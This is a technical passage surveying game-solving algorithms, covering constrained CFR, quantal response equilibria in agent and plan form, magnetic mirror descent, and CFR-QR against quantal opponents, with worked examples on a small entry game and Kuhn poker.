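Two of the paper's rules are enough to derive CFR. The rule for mixtures applies to the choice between actions. The other rule covers independent decisions, such as the opening moves with different cards, where each decision can have its own minimiser and the regrets add up. Later work, such as *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021), has reused the mixture rule outside zero-sum games.

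Both rules build a large strategy set out of separate pieces, but a budget restricts the finished set and makes the pieces depend on one another. Farina and colleagues offer two ways to handle this kind of constraint.

One method uses penalties and includes Constrained CFR as a special case. It penalises the regret minimiser only in rounds when its strategy breaks the constraint. Another regret minimiser can set the penalty weight, as in Constrained CFR, or the weight can stay fixed at κLD, where L bounds the size of the losses, D is the diameter of the strategy set and κ is a large constant. With the fixed weight, the average strategy violates the constraint by at most 1/κ plus a vanishing term. A fixed weight does not have to be learned, but a large one inflates the losses and makes low regret harder to achieve.

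The other is projection. An ordinary regret minimiser proposes a strategy x without regard to the constraint, and the player uses the nearest allowed strategy, [x], instead. If the minimiser received only the original losses, it could keep proposing strategies far outside the limits. The method therefore adds a correction that makes it more expensive to move further away from [x]. With squared distance, the corrected loss vector is

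ℓ + 2α(x − [x]), with α = max(0, ℓ · ([x] − x)) / (2‖x − [x]‖²)

and α = 0 if x is already allowed. The correction at most doubles the size of the losses, so the regret guarantee survives with a somewhat larger constant.

In the entry game, suppose the minimiser proposes staying out and player 2 takes 5. With the coordinates in the order (stay out, enter), the proposal is (1, 0), the nearest allowed strategy is (0.8, 0.2) and the loss vector is (0, 5). The extra loss from projecting is 1 and the squared distance is 0.08, so α = 6.25. The correction is (2.5, −2.5), and the corrected losses are (2.5, 2.5). Both actions now have the same loss, so the minimiser's proposal doesn't change, and player 1 keeps entering with probability exactly 0.2. The correction lowers the loss of entering by 5 relative to staying out, and 5 is the correct multiplier. In constrained CFR, the multiplier swung up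 and down for 65 iterations before its average came close to 5.

| Method | Strategies during the run | Average strategy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CFR, β too low | May violate the limits | Violation can remain, up to Δ/β | One price per constraint |
| Constrained CFR, β above the right multipliers | May violate the limits | Violation shrinks at a rate of 1/√T | One price per constraint |
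| Fixed penalty κLD | May violate the limits | Violation of at most 1/κ in the limit | Almost none |
| Projection | Always within the limits | Always within the limits | One projection per iteration |

Projection is slow because the budget prevents direct use of the recursive methods that normally make it fast. *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (2024) reviews these methods, which find the nearest point of an unconstrained sequence-form set by solving each subtree and combining the answers. With a single linear budget, a program can still use them by subtracting a multiple of the budget's coefficients from the proposal, projecting as usual and adjusting the multiple by bisection until the budget holds. This takes a few dozen ordinary projections. Each further budget adds a dimension to the search. Farina and colleagues compare the two constructions only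 in theory, so it is unclear how much projection slows the algorithm in a large game.

A small repair to the average strategy may be enough for the many users who need only the final strategy to be within the limits. Suppose the average violates a convex constraint by v, and another known strategy satisfies it with slack s. Mixing in the second strategy with weight v/(v + s), in sequence form, removes the violation. In the entry game, the average after 65 iterations misses the limit by 0.001, and "always enter" has a slack of 0.8, so a weight of about 0.15 per cent is enough. Users can also check each candidate strategy before using it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) does this for a cap on how much a perfect opponent could win, by computing an exact best response to every strategy that CFR+ produces.

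### Shared limits and unknown costs

In all these methods, each constraint applies to one player and is known to everyone in advance. A constraint can also apply to both players jointly, such as a cap on how often player 1 enters and player 2 then takes 5. Each player's allowed strategies then depend on what the other does, so the regret argument, which compares play with one fixed set of strategies, no longer applies. The usual solution concept is the generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy within the shared constraint. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) identifies the loss of separate strategy sets as the central difficulty, both in proving that equilibria exist and in computing them.

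Multipliers still help when players share a constraint, but they can differ between players. Solvers typically use the same multiplier for everyone. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*, point out that this excludes other equilibria, some of which may be preferable, and compute equilibria with unequal multipliers. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) considers only a subset, called variational equilibria, because the full set is hard to compute. Like *Regret Circuits*, it notes that projection methods are efficient when the projection is easy to compute.

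Multi-agent reinforcement learning updates the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint penalty, in nearly the same way as Constrained CFR. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, clamps it between 0 and a maximum, and changes it more slowly than the agents' policies. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides a shared cost across agents and time steps to train their policies, but updates the multiplier using the total cost. Constrained CFR similarly assigns each action its own share of the penalty and updates the multiplier from the total. In both papers the agents pursue a joint objective and have no opponent, so the exploitability theorems do not carry over.

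The player may also have to learn the costs by playing. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies a player who faces a random, tree-form environment and observes a noisy payoff and a noisy cost after each round. Under a hard cost threshold, its algorithm achieves vanishing average regret if the player already knows a strategy that stays strictly below the threshold. This is a stronger assumption than Slater's condition, which requires only that such a strategy exists. *A Primal-Dual Approach for Online Learning in Constrained Tree-Form Sequential Decision Problems* (Pocelli, 2026) studies a closely related problem in which costs arrive at every step instead of only at the end of a round.

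*Exploiting Opponents Under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games* studies an artificial player that must keep a human opponent's expected payoff within set limits without knowing the human's strategy. The algorithm builds a confidence region for that strategy from past play and derives the artificial player's allowed strategies from it, so the constraints change as data come in. Constrained CFR's guarantees assume fixed constraints, so it would have to solve a new game after each change.

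In this literature, "constrained" often means something weaker than a limit that spans several decisions. In *Rapid Learning in Constrained Minimax Games with Negative Momentum* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), it means only that strategies must be valid probability distributions or sequence-form strategies. The paper's accelerated version of CFR+ reached far lower exploitability than CFR+ on standard benchmarks, but it does not handle budgets or risk caps.

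## Computing a quantal response equilibrium

Trembles and budgets shrink the set of allowed strategies, while a quantal response equilibrium keeps that set unchanged and adds a reward for randomness to the payoffs. The resulting equilibrium depends on where in the game tree the solver adds the reward. Two common choices give different equilibria, both called quantal response equilibria.

### The logit rule as payoff plus entropy

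Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response to models of random choice from psychology and statistics. Under the logit rule, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(λu(a)). In the first of two interpretations that Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) give in *What Game Are We Playing?*, the player sees each payoff with Gumbel noise added and picks the action that looks best.

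Algorithms use the second reading, in which there is no noise and the player maximises

Σ over a of x(a)u(a) + τH(x), with H(x) = −Σ over a of x(a) log x(a) and τ = 1/λ

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so u(a) − τ(log x(a) + 1) must be the same for every action. Solving for x(a) gives the logit rule.

In a choice between prizes of 1 and 5 at λ = 1, always taking 5 scores 5, because a certain choice has no entropy. A 50–50 mix scores 3 + 0.693 = 3.693. The logit mix takes 5 with probability 0.982 and scores 4.928 + 0.090 = 5.018. The best score always equals τ log Σ exp(u(a)/τ), the soft value of the decision. The slope of entropy is infinite where an action's probability is zero, so the best mix gives every action some probability at any finite λ.

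### Two forms in a game tree

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, used the agent form, in which a separate agent acts at every information set. Each agent applies the logit rule to the payoffs of its actions, given that play has reached the set. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that players in many multi-agent learning programs use logit choice at a fixed temperature τ in self-play, so these programs look for a quantal response equilibrium without naming it.

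The plan form applies the logit rule once, to plans for the whole game, using their expected payoffs before play begins. It uses the reduced normal form, which counts two plans as one if they differ only at decisions that their own earlier choices rule out. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has 64 plans but only 27 reduced ones. With each of the three cards, player 1 can bet, check and call, or check and fold. If player 1 bets, the choice between calling and folding after a check never arises.

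In the entry game, the choice is between prizes of 1 and 5 in the agent form and between p and 5p in the plan form, where p is the probability that player 1 enters.

| Precision λ | Agent form: player 1 enters | Agent form: player 2 takes 5 | Plan form: player 1 enters | Plan form: player 2 takes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.881 | 0.160 | 0.579 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.982 | 0.041 | 0.541 |
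| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.505 |
| 5 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.500 |

In the plan form, the probability that player 2 takes 5 peaks at about 58 per cent near λ = 0.4, then falls back towards one half as the precision λ increases.

In the plan form, a player at an information set responds by the logit rule to each action's counterfactual value plus τ times the entropy of the player's own later decisions. Counterfactual values are weighted by w, the probability that chance and the opponent play towards the information set. The agent form divides out w and ignores later entropy. The plan form therefore acts like a logit rule with precision λw instead of λ at each information set. Chance alone can make w small. At player 1's opening move in Kuhn poker, w is 1/3 when the player holds the Queen, and it would be about 1/1000 in a game with a thousand possible hands.

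The forms also differ at λ = 0, where play is uniform over plans in the plan form and over actions in the agent form. In Kuhn poker, a first player holding the Queen has three reduced plans, one of which is to bet, so they bet with probability 1/3 in the plan form and 1/2 in the agent form.

For the same reason, the agent form depends on how the tree is drawn. Suppose a player can stop, or continue and then choose left or right, and all payoffs are equal. In the agent form, the player stops half the time. If the two decisions are merged into a single three-way choice, the player stops a third of the time, although the game is strategically the same. In the plan form, the player stops a third of the time in both cases. Many theorists consider this dependence a defect, a violation of the principle known as invariance. McKelvey and Palfrey treat it as a testable prediction and report that it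 matches some experiments in which people played differently drawn versions of the same game.

They also compared the agent form with data from other experiments. In signalling games, where one player's move may reveal private information, it predicted the observed patterns even where a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium predicted something else. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. Standard theory predicts that the first player will end the game immediately, but people often pass. Earlier work explained this by altruism, but the agent form accounts for it without altruism. These results support the agent form as a description of people, but they give no evidence about the algorithms below because the games are not zero-sum.

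### The limit of high precision

As λ grows, the agent form approaches a sequential equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies and beliefs at every information set. Every choice must be best given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for strategies that play every action with positive probability. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit agent form selects a single sequential equilibrium in generic games (all games except those with coincidences among the payoffs). In the entry game it selects "stay out, take 5".

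A sequential equilibrium need not be an extensive-form perfect equilibrium (EFPE). In Ganzfried's stop-or-continue tree, the only EFPE is to stop. In the agent form, stopping gives a payoff of 1, while continuing gives 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏ) and otherwise 0, where k is the precision. Stopping is therefore better by 1/(1 + eᵏ) in expectation, and this advantage shrinks much faster than k grows. The player stops with probability 0.57 when k = 1, and this probability approaches one half as k rises.

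The game with two doors shows another difference between the concepts. With equal trembles at both doors, Left is player 2's better reply. But a logit player 1 less often uses the door where it loses more. If player 2 always replied Left, entrants would lose 5 at the north door and 1 at the south, so almost all would enter from the south and Right would be better. If player 2 always replied Right, almost all would enter from the north and Left would be better. In the limit, player 2 replies Left a third of the time, and the entrant is in the north with probability one third. This limit is an EFPE if each action may have its own minimum probability, as in the definition of Farina and colleagues, but not if all minimums are equal.

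The limit of the plan form need not even be a sequential equilibrium. In the plan form of the entry game, player 2's information-set regret rises from 1.84 at λ = 1 to 1.98 at λ = 2, approaching 2 as λ grows. In the agent form, it falls from 0.07 to 0.001 over the same range.

### Why dilated entropy gives the plan form

A program cannot apply the logit rule to plans one by one in a game of any size. Ling and colleagues cite a one-card poker game in which each player has 26 two-way decisions, and hence 2²⁶ plans, about 67 million. In sequence form, a strategy for this game has only 52 numbers besides the empty sequence. They proved that the regularised saddle-point problem gives exactly the equilibrium over reduced plans if each player's penalty ψ is dilated entropy:

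ψ(x) = Σ over I of π(x, I) × Σ over a of x(I, a) log x(I, a)

Here x(I, a) is the probability of action a at information set I, and π(x, I) is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching I.

The entropy of a sequence of choices can be added up stage by stage. Suppose that player 1, holding the Queen, checks with probability 0.8 and then calls half the time. The three reduced plans have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and their entropy is 1.055. The opening move has entropy 0.500 and the reply has entropy 0.693. The reply matters only after a check, so we weight its entropy by 0.8, and the total is again 0.500 + 0.8 × 0.693 = 1.055.

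Parallel decisions need one more step, because Player 1 also makes choices with the Jack and the King, and many different mixtures of the 27 plans produce the same behaviour with each card. A plan's payoff is the sum of what it earns with each card, so under the logit rule its probability is a product with one factor per card. The choices with different cards are therefore independent, and their entropies add up. Ling and colleagues' proof applies this argument from the bottom of the tree upwards, replacing the decisions that follow an action with a list of their combinations until only plans are left.

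This entropy uses only the player's own probability of reaching each information set. In the entry game, player 2 therefore gets the full entropy reward for mixing between 1 and 5, no matter how rarely player 1 enters.

Ling and colleagues solved the problem with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives and solves a system of linear equations at every step. They wanted to infer a game's payoffs from observed play. Nash equilibria are unsuitable for this because a small change in payoffs can make them jump, whereas the quantal equilibrium changes smoothly. However, the computation needed for Newton steps grows too fast for large games. Hou (2026) also works in sequence form, but covers games that can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum, and follows a smooth path of equilibria instead of solving a saddle-point problem.

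### Quantal equilibria by local regret minimisation

Dilated entropy has the form of loss that the regret decomposition theorem allows, so the 2018 paper in which Farina and colleagues proved the theorem also contains the first algorithm that computes the plan form by minimising regret locally. It has the structure of CFR, with online gradient descent in place of regret matching at each information set:

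1. Go through the player's information sets from the leaves to the root. At each one, compute v(a), the counterfactual value of action a including the penalised values of the information sets below it.
2. Form the local loss, −Σ x(a)v(a) + τΣ x(a) log x(a). The first part is the loss in ordinary CFR and the second is the entropy penalty.
3. Take a gradient step of size η, which changes each x(a) to x(a) + η(v(a) − τ(log x(a) + 1)).
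4. Project the result onto the set of probability distributions.
5. Pass the value of the strategy that was just played, Σ x(a)v(a) + τH(x), up to the information set above.
6. After each iteration, update the average of the sequence-form strategies.

In the third step, log x(a) is infinite when x(a) is zero, and the projection can produce zeros, so a program has to keep every probability above a small floor. The fifth step implements the plan form's reward for later entropy.

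Suppose both players in the entry game start at 50–50 and update at the same time, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. At first the entropy terms are equal and cancel, so only payoffs matter.

| Updates | Player 1 enters | Player 2 takes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.661 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.647 |
| Equilibrium | 0.041 | 0.541 |

While player 1 still enters often, player 2 learns to prefer 5. After the third update, the payoffs at stake are too small to outweigh the entropy term, so player 2 moves back towards 50–50. In plain CFR, the accumulated regrets would have preserved the preference for 5.

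Farina and colleagues tested the algorithm on Leduc 5 and on Goofspiel with four cards per player, where players bid hidden cards for prizes. They compared it with CFR+ computing a Nash equilibrium, and measured each algorithm by the gap in the problem it was solving. In Goofspiel, the quantal solver's gap in the regularised game fell far faster than the gap for CFR+. In Leduc 5, the two gaps fell at similar rates, and the quantal solver's was smaller by the end. They concluded that quantal equilibria should be computable in games as large as those CFR+ can handle.

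These 2018 results suggest that the method can scale, but they compare methods on different problems. A regularised game is strongly convex, which makes it easier to solve, and in the same experiments with a squared-distance penalty, the advantage disappeared when the penalty was extremely small. Farina and colleagues also counted iterations instead of running time, and each iteration includes a projection that CFR+ does not need. On the other hand, they tuned their algorithm very little, and they expected methods that exploit strong convexity to do much better than plain gradient descent.

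### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria …*, dropped the averaging. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, balances payoff against two distances. One is the distance from the current strategy πₜ, which limits the size of each step. The other is the distance from a fixed strategy ρ, the magnet, which pulls play towards itself. At one decision with action values qₜ, the next strategy maximises

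Σ π(a)qₜ(a) − τKL(π, ρ) − (1/η)KL(π, πₜ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(τη) × exp(ηqₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + τη))

If the magnet is uniform, it contributes the same factor to every action, which cancels when the strategy is normalized. Once the strategy stops changing, log π(a) equals q(a)/τ plus a constant, which is the logit rule with λ = 1/τ. Without the magnet, the update becomes multiplicative weights, whose strategies can cycle forever in games such as matching pennies.

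#### The proved rate

Sokota and colleagues proved that in single-move zero-sum games, the strategies themselves converge to the quantal equilibrium if the step size η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. Each iteration multiplies the divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ητ), so the convergence rate is linear.

The entry game has L = 5. At λ = 1, the largest permitted step is 0.04, and the first update moves player 1's entry probability from 0.5 to 0.471 and player 2's probability of taking 5 from 0.5 to 0.519. The theorem guarantees a divergence below one in a million after 336 updates. At λ = 10, the largest permitted step is 0.004, and the same guarantee requires about 34,000 updates. The number of updates grows with (L/τ)², so raising the precision λ tenfold requires about 100 times as many.

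For game trees, the proof applies to updates of the whole sequence-form strategy, with distance measured by dilated entropy. Each update sweeps the tree once from the leaves to the root, making a logit choice at every information set and passing its soft value up. The strategies converge at a linear rate to the plan form. Earlier first-order methods for trees had guarantees only for the average iterate. The theorem is less concrete for trees than for single-move games because the safe step size depends on the strong convexity constant of the dilated entropy, and the proof uses only the fact that this constant exists, not its value.

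A program can also apply the simple update separately at every information set, using payoffs conditional on play reaching that set. This behavioural version leads to a different equilibrium, because its resting points are equilibria of the agent form. It also lacks the other version's guarantee, since Sokota and colleagues have no proof that it converges.

#### Experiments

The experiments on single-move games used four payoff matrices from the board game Diplomacy, the largest with 50 actions per player. Magnetic mirror descent and two earlier algorithms all converged exponentially fast, in line with their theorems. For sequential games, Sokota and colleagues used Kuhn poker, a small version of Hex with hidden moves, four-sided Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. The sequence-form version converged at a linear rate on all four. For Kuhn poker and Hex, the researchers checked its strategies against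 solutions from Gambit, an established game theory package. The other two games were difficult to solve with Gambit because of their size, so the researchers measured the gap of the regularised game instead. The behavioural version, with a step size of τ/10, converged to the agent form on the same games, although this convergence has not been proved.

They then used the behavioural version to look for Nash equilibria. With a fixed temperature it reached low exploitability, but its target was still a quantal equilibrium. Two variants remove this limit. One shrinks the temperature and the step size during the run. The other keeps the temperature fixed and moves the magnet slowly towards the current strategy, which weakens its pull as the strategy settles. Both variants matched or beat CFR, but CFR+ did best overall. CFR+ or one of its successors is therefore still the better choice for finding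 a Nash equilibrium in a tabular game that fits in memory.

The algorithm needs no average strategy, so with neural networks it avoids storing many networks or training another one to imitate them. Sokota and colleagues turned PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into magnetic mirror descent by changing its penalty term. They tested it on hidden-move versions of 3 × 3 Hex and tic-tac-toe, which are too large for exact evaluation. After 10 million steps, the resulting strategies were much less exploitable than those from ordinary PPO or neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method built for such games. They estimated exploitability by training an opponent against each strategy, which gives only a lower bound because a weak opponent can make a strategy look safer than it is.

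#### Noisy payoffs and a third form

Algorithms that learn from sampled play receive noisy payoffs. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case in which each iteration samples a single play of the game. It used a related algorithm, follow-the-regularised-leader, with an added penalty for distance from an anchor strategy. The penalty made the last iterate more stable and gave much lower exploitability than without it. The paper tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions as the penalty. The usual direction did as well or better on most benchmark games, while the reverse did better on Leduc poker, partly because it adds less sampling noise.

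Penalties of this kind do not produce the plan form, because the opponent's probability of reaching a decision multiplies the penalty as well as the payoff. Sokota and colleagues describe a closely related concept, the MiniMaxEnt equilibrium, in which players are rewarded for their own entropy and penalized for their opponent's. In the entry game with λ = 1, player 2 still takes 5 with probability 0.982, but player 1 enters with probability 0.0066 instead of the agent form's 0.0072, because entering now also gives player 2 a chance to receive an entropy reward. The difference is small here but grows with the number of later decisions.

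### Markov games

In a Markov game, the players see a common state, choose actions at the same time, and move to a new state that depends on those actions. Since they know the state, a solver can treat each state as a small single-move game whose payoffs include the value of future play. Quantal equilibria suit this approach because each small game has a unique one that changes smoothly with these values, whereas Nash equilibria may jump. Recent theorems use this property but require strong assumptions.

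Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, considers three or more players on a network who play pairwise games with their neighbours. All players' payoffs must add up to zero, and transitions must either be a weighted mixture of effects from single players who are connected to everyone or not depend on actions. The game lasts a fixed number of steps H, and the players know the rewards and transitions and see one another's strategies. Every state then has a unique quantal equilibrium. The values Ma passes back from later states contain payoffs but no entropy, so this equilibrium is the agent form.

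Ma's algorithm updates all states at once, without solving each small game separately. After t iterations, no player can gain more by deviating than τH log A, where A is the largest number of actions, plus an error term that shrinks roughly like (1 − ητ)^(t/2). The τH log A term arises because the algorithm computes a quantal equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Setting τ = ε/(2H log A) limits this term to ε/2, and the number of iterations needed with N players is then proportional to N²H³ log A/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In ten random games with three players, two states and five steps, a lower temperature gave a smaller final error but took longer to reach it, consistent with the bound. The fixed number of steps is essential because finding stationary equilibria in infinite-horizon versions of these games is computationally hard in general.

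Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, drop the zero-sum assumption for two-player games. Each player is risk-averse as well as quantal, and evaluates a strategy against the worst opponent near the expected one, with a penalty for distance from the expected opponent. If the penalties are strong enough, each state has a unique equilibrium for any payoffs. Updating the values from one state to the next then brings any two sets of values closer together, so repeated updates converge.

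The abstract promises convergence for all such games with discounting, but the theorem limits the discount factor γ, the weight of the next step's value relative to the present:

γ ≤ α/(α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂))

Here α is the strength of the penalties, L is how fast the risk penalty can change, and A₁ and A₂ are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each and α = L, the limit is 0.15. A discount factor of 0.9 would require α to be about 51 times L, so either the players would have to be far from rational or the future would have to matter little.

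A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the risk penalty to be both strongly convex and a metric, a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. No function satisfies all these conditions. Under strong convexity, the midpoint between two strategies is less than half as far from each of them as they are from each other. The distances to the midpoint therefore add up to less than the distance between the strategies, which violates the triangle inequality. This argument does not apply to an asymmetric penalty, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric, also violates the triangle inequality. The paper contains no experiments, so the theorem's practical scope is unclear.

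*EvoQRE* (2026) applies quantal equilibria to simulated traffic, where drivers have different aims and choose from continuous actions. It proves convergence to a logit equilibrium for many-player general-sum Markov games under monotonicity assumptions. Monotonicity holds automatically in two-player zero-sum matrix games but has to be assumed for traffic. All three results assume that players always know the state, so the results do not replace the sequence-form theorems for games with hidden information, like poker.

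### Choosing the precision and recognising the wrong form

The right λ depends on the purpose. To describe how people behave, a modeller fits λ to recorded play. Suppose that player 2 takes 5 after 98 of 100 entries. In the agent form, the odds of 49 to 1 must equal e^(4λ), so λ = 0.97. In the plan form no value of λ fits, because the probability never exceeds 0.583. A poor fit at rarely reached positions but a good fit near the root therefore suggests that the modeller used the plan form for players who decide as they go.

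A fitted λ depends on the unit of payoff. If prizes are in cents instead of dollars, every payoff is a hundred times larger, so λ must be a hundred times smaller to describe the same play. This is why Ling and colleagues could fix λ at 1 when they inferred payoffs from play. Their method can recover at most the product of λ and the payoffs, and only if the payoffs depend on few unknown parameters, because many payoff matrices lead to the same equilibrium. In the plan form, λ also does not carry over from one game to another, since its effect at each information set depends on w. A λ that gives sensible play in three-card poker would give nearly random play with a thousand possible hands.

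If the aim is a Nash equilibrium and entropy only stabilises the algorithm, the tolerated exploitability determines λ. At a quantal equilibrium in plan form, no player can gain more payoff by deviating than the deviation costs in entropy, and the entropy of N plans is at most log N. The exploitability is therefore at most

τ(log N₁ + log N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of reduced plans. In Kuhn poker these are 27 and 64, so the bound is 7.45τ, and an exploitability below 0.01 requires λ of at least 745. This is a worst case. In the entry game with λ = 1, the bound is 1.39 and the actual exploitability is 0.2. Running at a high precision from the start is slow, so it makes sense to begin with a low λ and raise it during the run, as Sokota and colleagues did.

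Raising λ also tests whether the solver is using the wrong form. If exploitability falls but the largest information-set regret does not, as in the plan form of the entry game, the solver is applying the entropy reward at full weight to positions that the opponent rarely reaches. A user who wants good play at those positions needs the agent form, or entropy combined with trembles.

Two other checks take less computation. The first is to run the solver on Kuhn poker at λ = 0, where a player opening with a Queen should bet a third of the time in the plan form and half the time in the agent form. The second is to measure the gap of the solver's strategies in the game with dilated entropy. This gap goes to zero for a plan-form solver but settles at a positive value for an agent-form solver. In the entry game at λ = 1, the exact agent equilibrium has a gap of 0.59, so a correct agent-form solver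 could appear not to have converged.

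## Playing against a quantal or otherwise imperfect opponent

In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make logit errors. A program that plays against people has no reason to make such errors. It can use a model of the opponent's errors to win more than an equilibrium strategy would, at the risk that the model is wrong.

### Best response or commitment

Let QR(x) be the opponent's quantal response to the rational player's strategy x. Milec and colleagues define two solutions. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, x is a best response to QR(x), so the rational player cannot gain by switching while the opponent's play stays the same. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, x gives the rational player the highest payoff, given that the opponent's play changes with x. The name comes from games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. If the follower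 is perfectly rational and the game is zero-sum, the best commitment is a Nash strategy.

With a quantal follower the two solutions can differ, as in a game that Milec and colleagues use as an example. The payoffs are those of the row player, who is rational:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | 8 |
| Y | −2.2 | −2.5 |

X is better than Y in both columns, so no best response uses Y, and the value of the game is −2. In the quantal Nash equilibrium at λ = 1, the row player plays X, the column player almost always chooses A because B would be worse by 10, and the row player earns −2.00. In the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the row player commits to playing Y, the dominated row, with probability 0.84. A is then worth 2.17 to the column player and B 0.79, so the column player chooses B 20 per cent of the time and the row player earns −1.89, a gain of 0.11. This requires commitment, because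 if the column player's choices stayed fixed, the row player would do better by switching to X, which would earn about 0.02. A perfect opponent would always choose A and hold the row player to −2.17, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.17.

The difference is larger in the entry game when player 1 is quantal with λ = 1 and player 2 is rational. Taking 5 is player 2's best response to any positive rate of entry, so in the quantal Nash equilibrium it always takes 5 and earns 0.033 per game. The best commitment is to take 5 only 7 per cent of the time. Player 1 then enters with probability 0.22, and player 2 earns 0.28.

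Even in a game with only one Nash equilibrium, a quantal Nash strategy can earn less against a logit opponent than the Nash strategy does. Milec and colleagues construct a matrix game in which the rational player earns 1.6438 with the Nash strategy and 1.6366 with the quantal Nash strategy. Rescaling the payoffs produces such a game for every λ.

### CFR-QR

In 2014, Davis, Burch and Bowling, in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, introduced CFR-f, in which one player learns by CFR and the other always plays a fixed response function f. Milec and colleagues use the quantal response as f and call the result CFR-QR:

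1. Start the rational player with a uniform strategy and compute the opponent's quantal response to it.
2. Update the rational player's strategy by one ordinary CFR step against this response, with regret matching+ at each information set.
3. Compute a fresh quantal response to the new strategy. The opponent keeps no regret totals.
4. Update the rational player's average strategy, and return to the second step.

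In the entry game, player 2 starts by taking 1 or 5 with equal probability, and player 1 responds by entering with probability 0.047. Taking 1 has a counterfactual value of 0.047 and taking 5 has a value of 0.237, so player 2 switches to always taking 5. Player 1 responds by entering with probability 0.007. Taking 5 is still better, so the strategies stop changing. The algorithm has found the quantal Nash equilibrium in one update, but player 2's expected payoff has fallen from 0.142 to 0.033.

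The opponent in CFR-QR applies the logit rule to counterfactual values at each information set. These values are defined even at information sets the rational player never reaches, as regret minimisation requires. McKelvey and Palfrey's agent form instead uses payoffs conditional on reaching the information set, which are undefined there. However, using counterfactual values makes the modelled opponent careless at rarely reached positions, as in the plan form, so a λ fitted to people with the agent form cannot simply be reused in CFR-QR.

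### The convergence of CFR-QR is a conjecture

Milec and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that CFR-QR converges to a quantal Nash equilibrium in both matrix games and game trees. They support the conjecture with tests on more than 20,000 games. In every game, the rational player's strategy came within 10⁻⁶ of a best response to the opponent's quantal response in fewer than 100,000 iterations.

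They tried to adapt three existing proofs. One is for CFR-BR, where the opponent plays an exact best response in every round and so never has positive regret. But a quantal opponent always has positive regret, because it keeps choosing inferior actions.

For zero-sum matrix games with a logit opponent, there is a way round this obstacle. Consider the regularised game in which only the opponent's payoff includes entropy:

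max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy + (1/λ) Σ y(b) log y(b)

The opponent's exact best response in this game is the logit response, so here the opponent has no regret at all. The theorem on regularised games that Farina and colleagues proved in 2018 then bounds the gap of the average strategies by the rational player's average regret, ε. Because the entropy term is strongly convex, a small gap forces the opponent's average strategy to lie close to the logit response to the rational player's average x̄. It follows that x̄ is within

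ε + Δ√(2λε)

of a best response to QR(x̄), where Δ is the range of payoffs. This goes to zero as ε does, so the conjecture holds in this case. The guaranteed rate is only of order T^(−1/4), far slower than what Milec and colleagues observed.

The argument extends to game trees in which the opponent moves at most once per play. It fails when the opponent moves several times in a row, because the opponent in CFR-QR ignores the entropy of its own later decisions and so does not play the best response of any game with dilated entropy. A solver could restore the guarantee by using the plan-form response, which passes soft values up the tree, but this would change the opponent model.

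The conjecture also covers games that are not zero-sum, where a fast general guarantee is unlikely. Milec and colleagues prove that finding a quantal Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The proof uses the fact that a logit opponent with a high enough λ almost best-responds, so the quantal Nash equilibrium is almost a Nash equilibrium.

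### When regret methods find the best commitment

The 2014 paper by Davis, Burch and Bowling gives a condition under which CFR-f finds the best commitment. They call f a pretty-good response if the opponent never does better by responding to a strategy that the learner is not playing:

u₂(x, f(x)) ≥ u₂(x, f(x′)) for all x and x′

Let x* be the best commitment. In a zero-sum game, the condition means that x* earns at least as much against the responses f(xₜ) from the run as against its own response f(x*). Because the learner has low regret, it earns on average at most ε less than x* would have earned against those responses. The condition also implies that the average strategy earns at least as much against its own response as the learner earned on average during the run. The average strategy's payoff is therefore within ε of the best commitment's.

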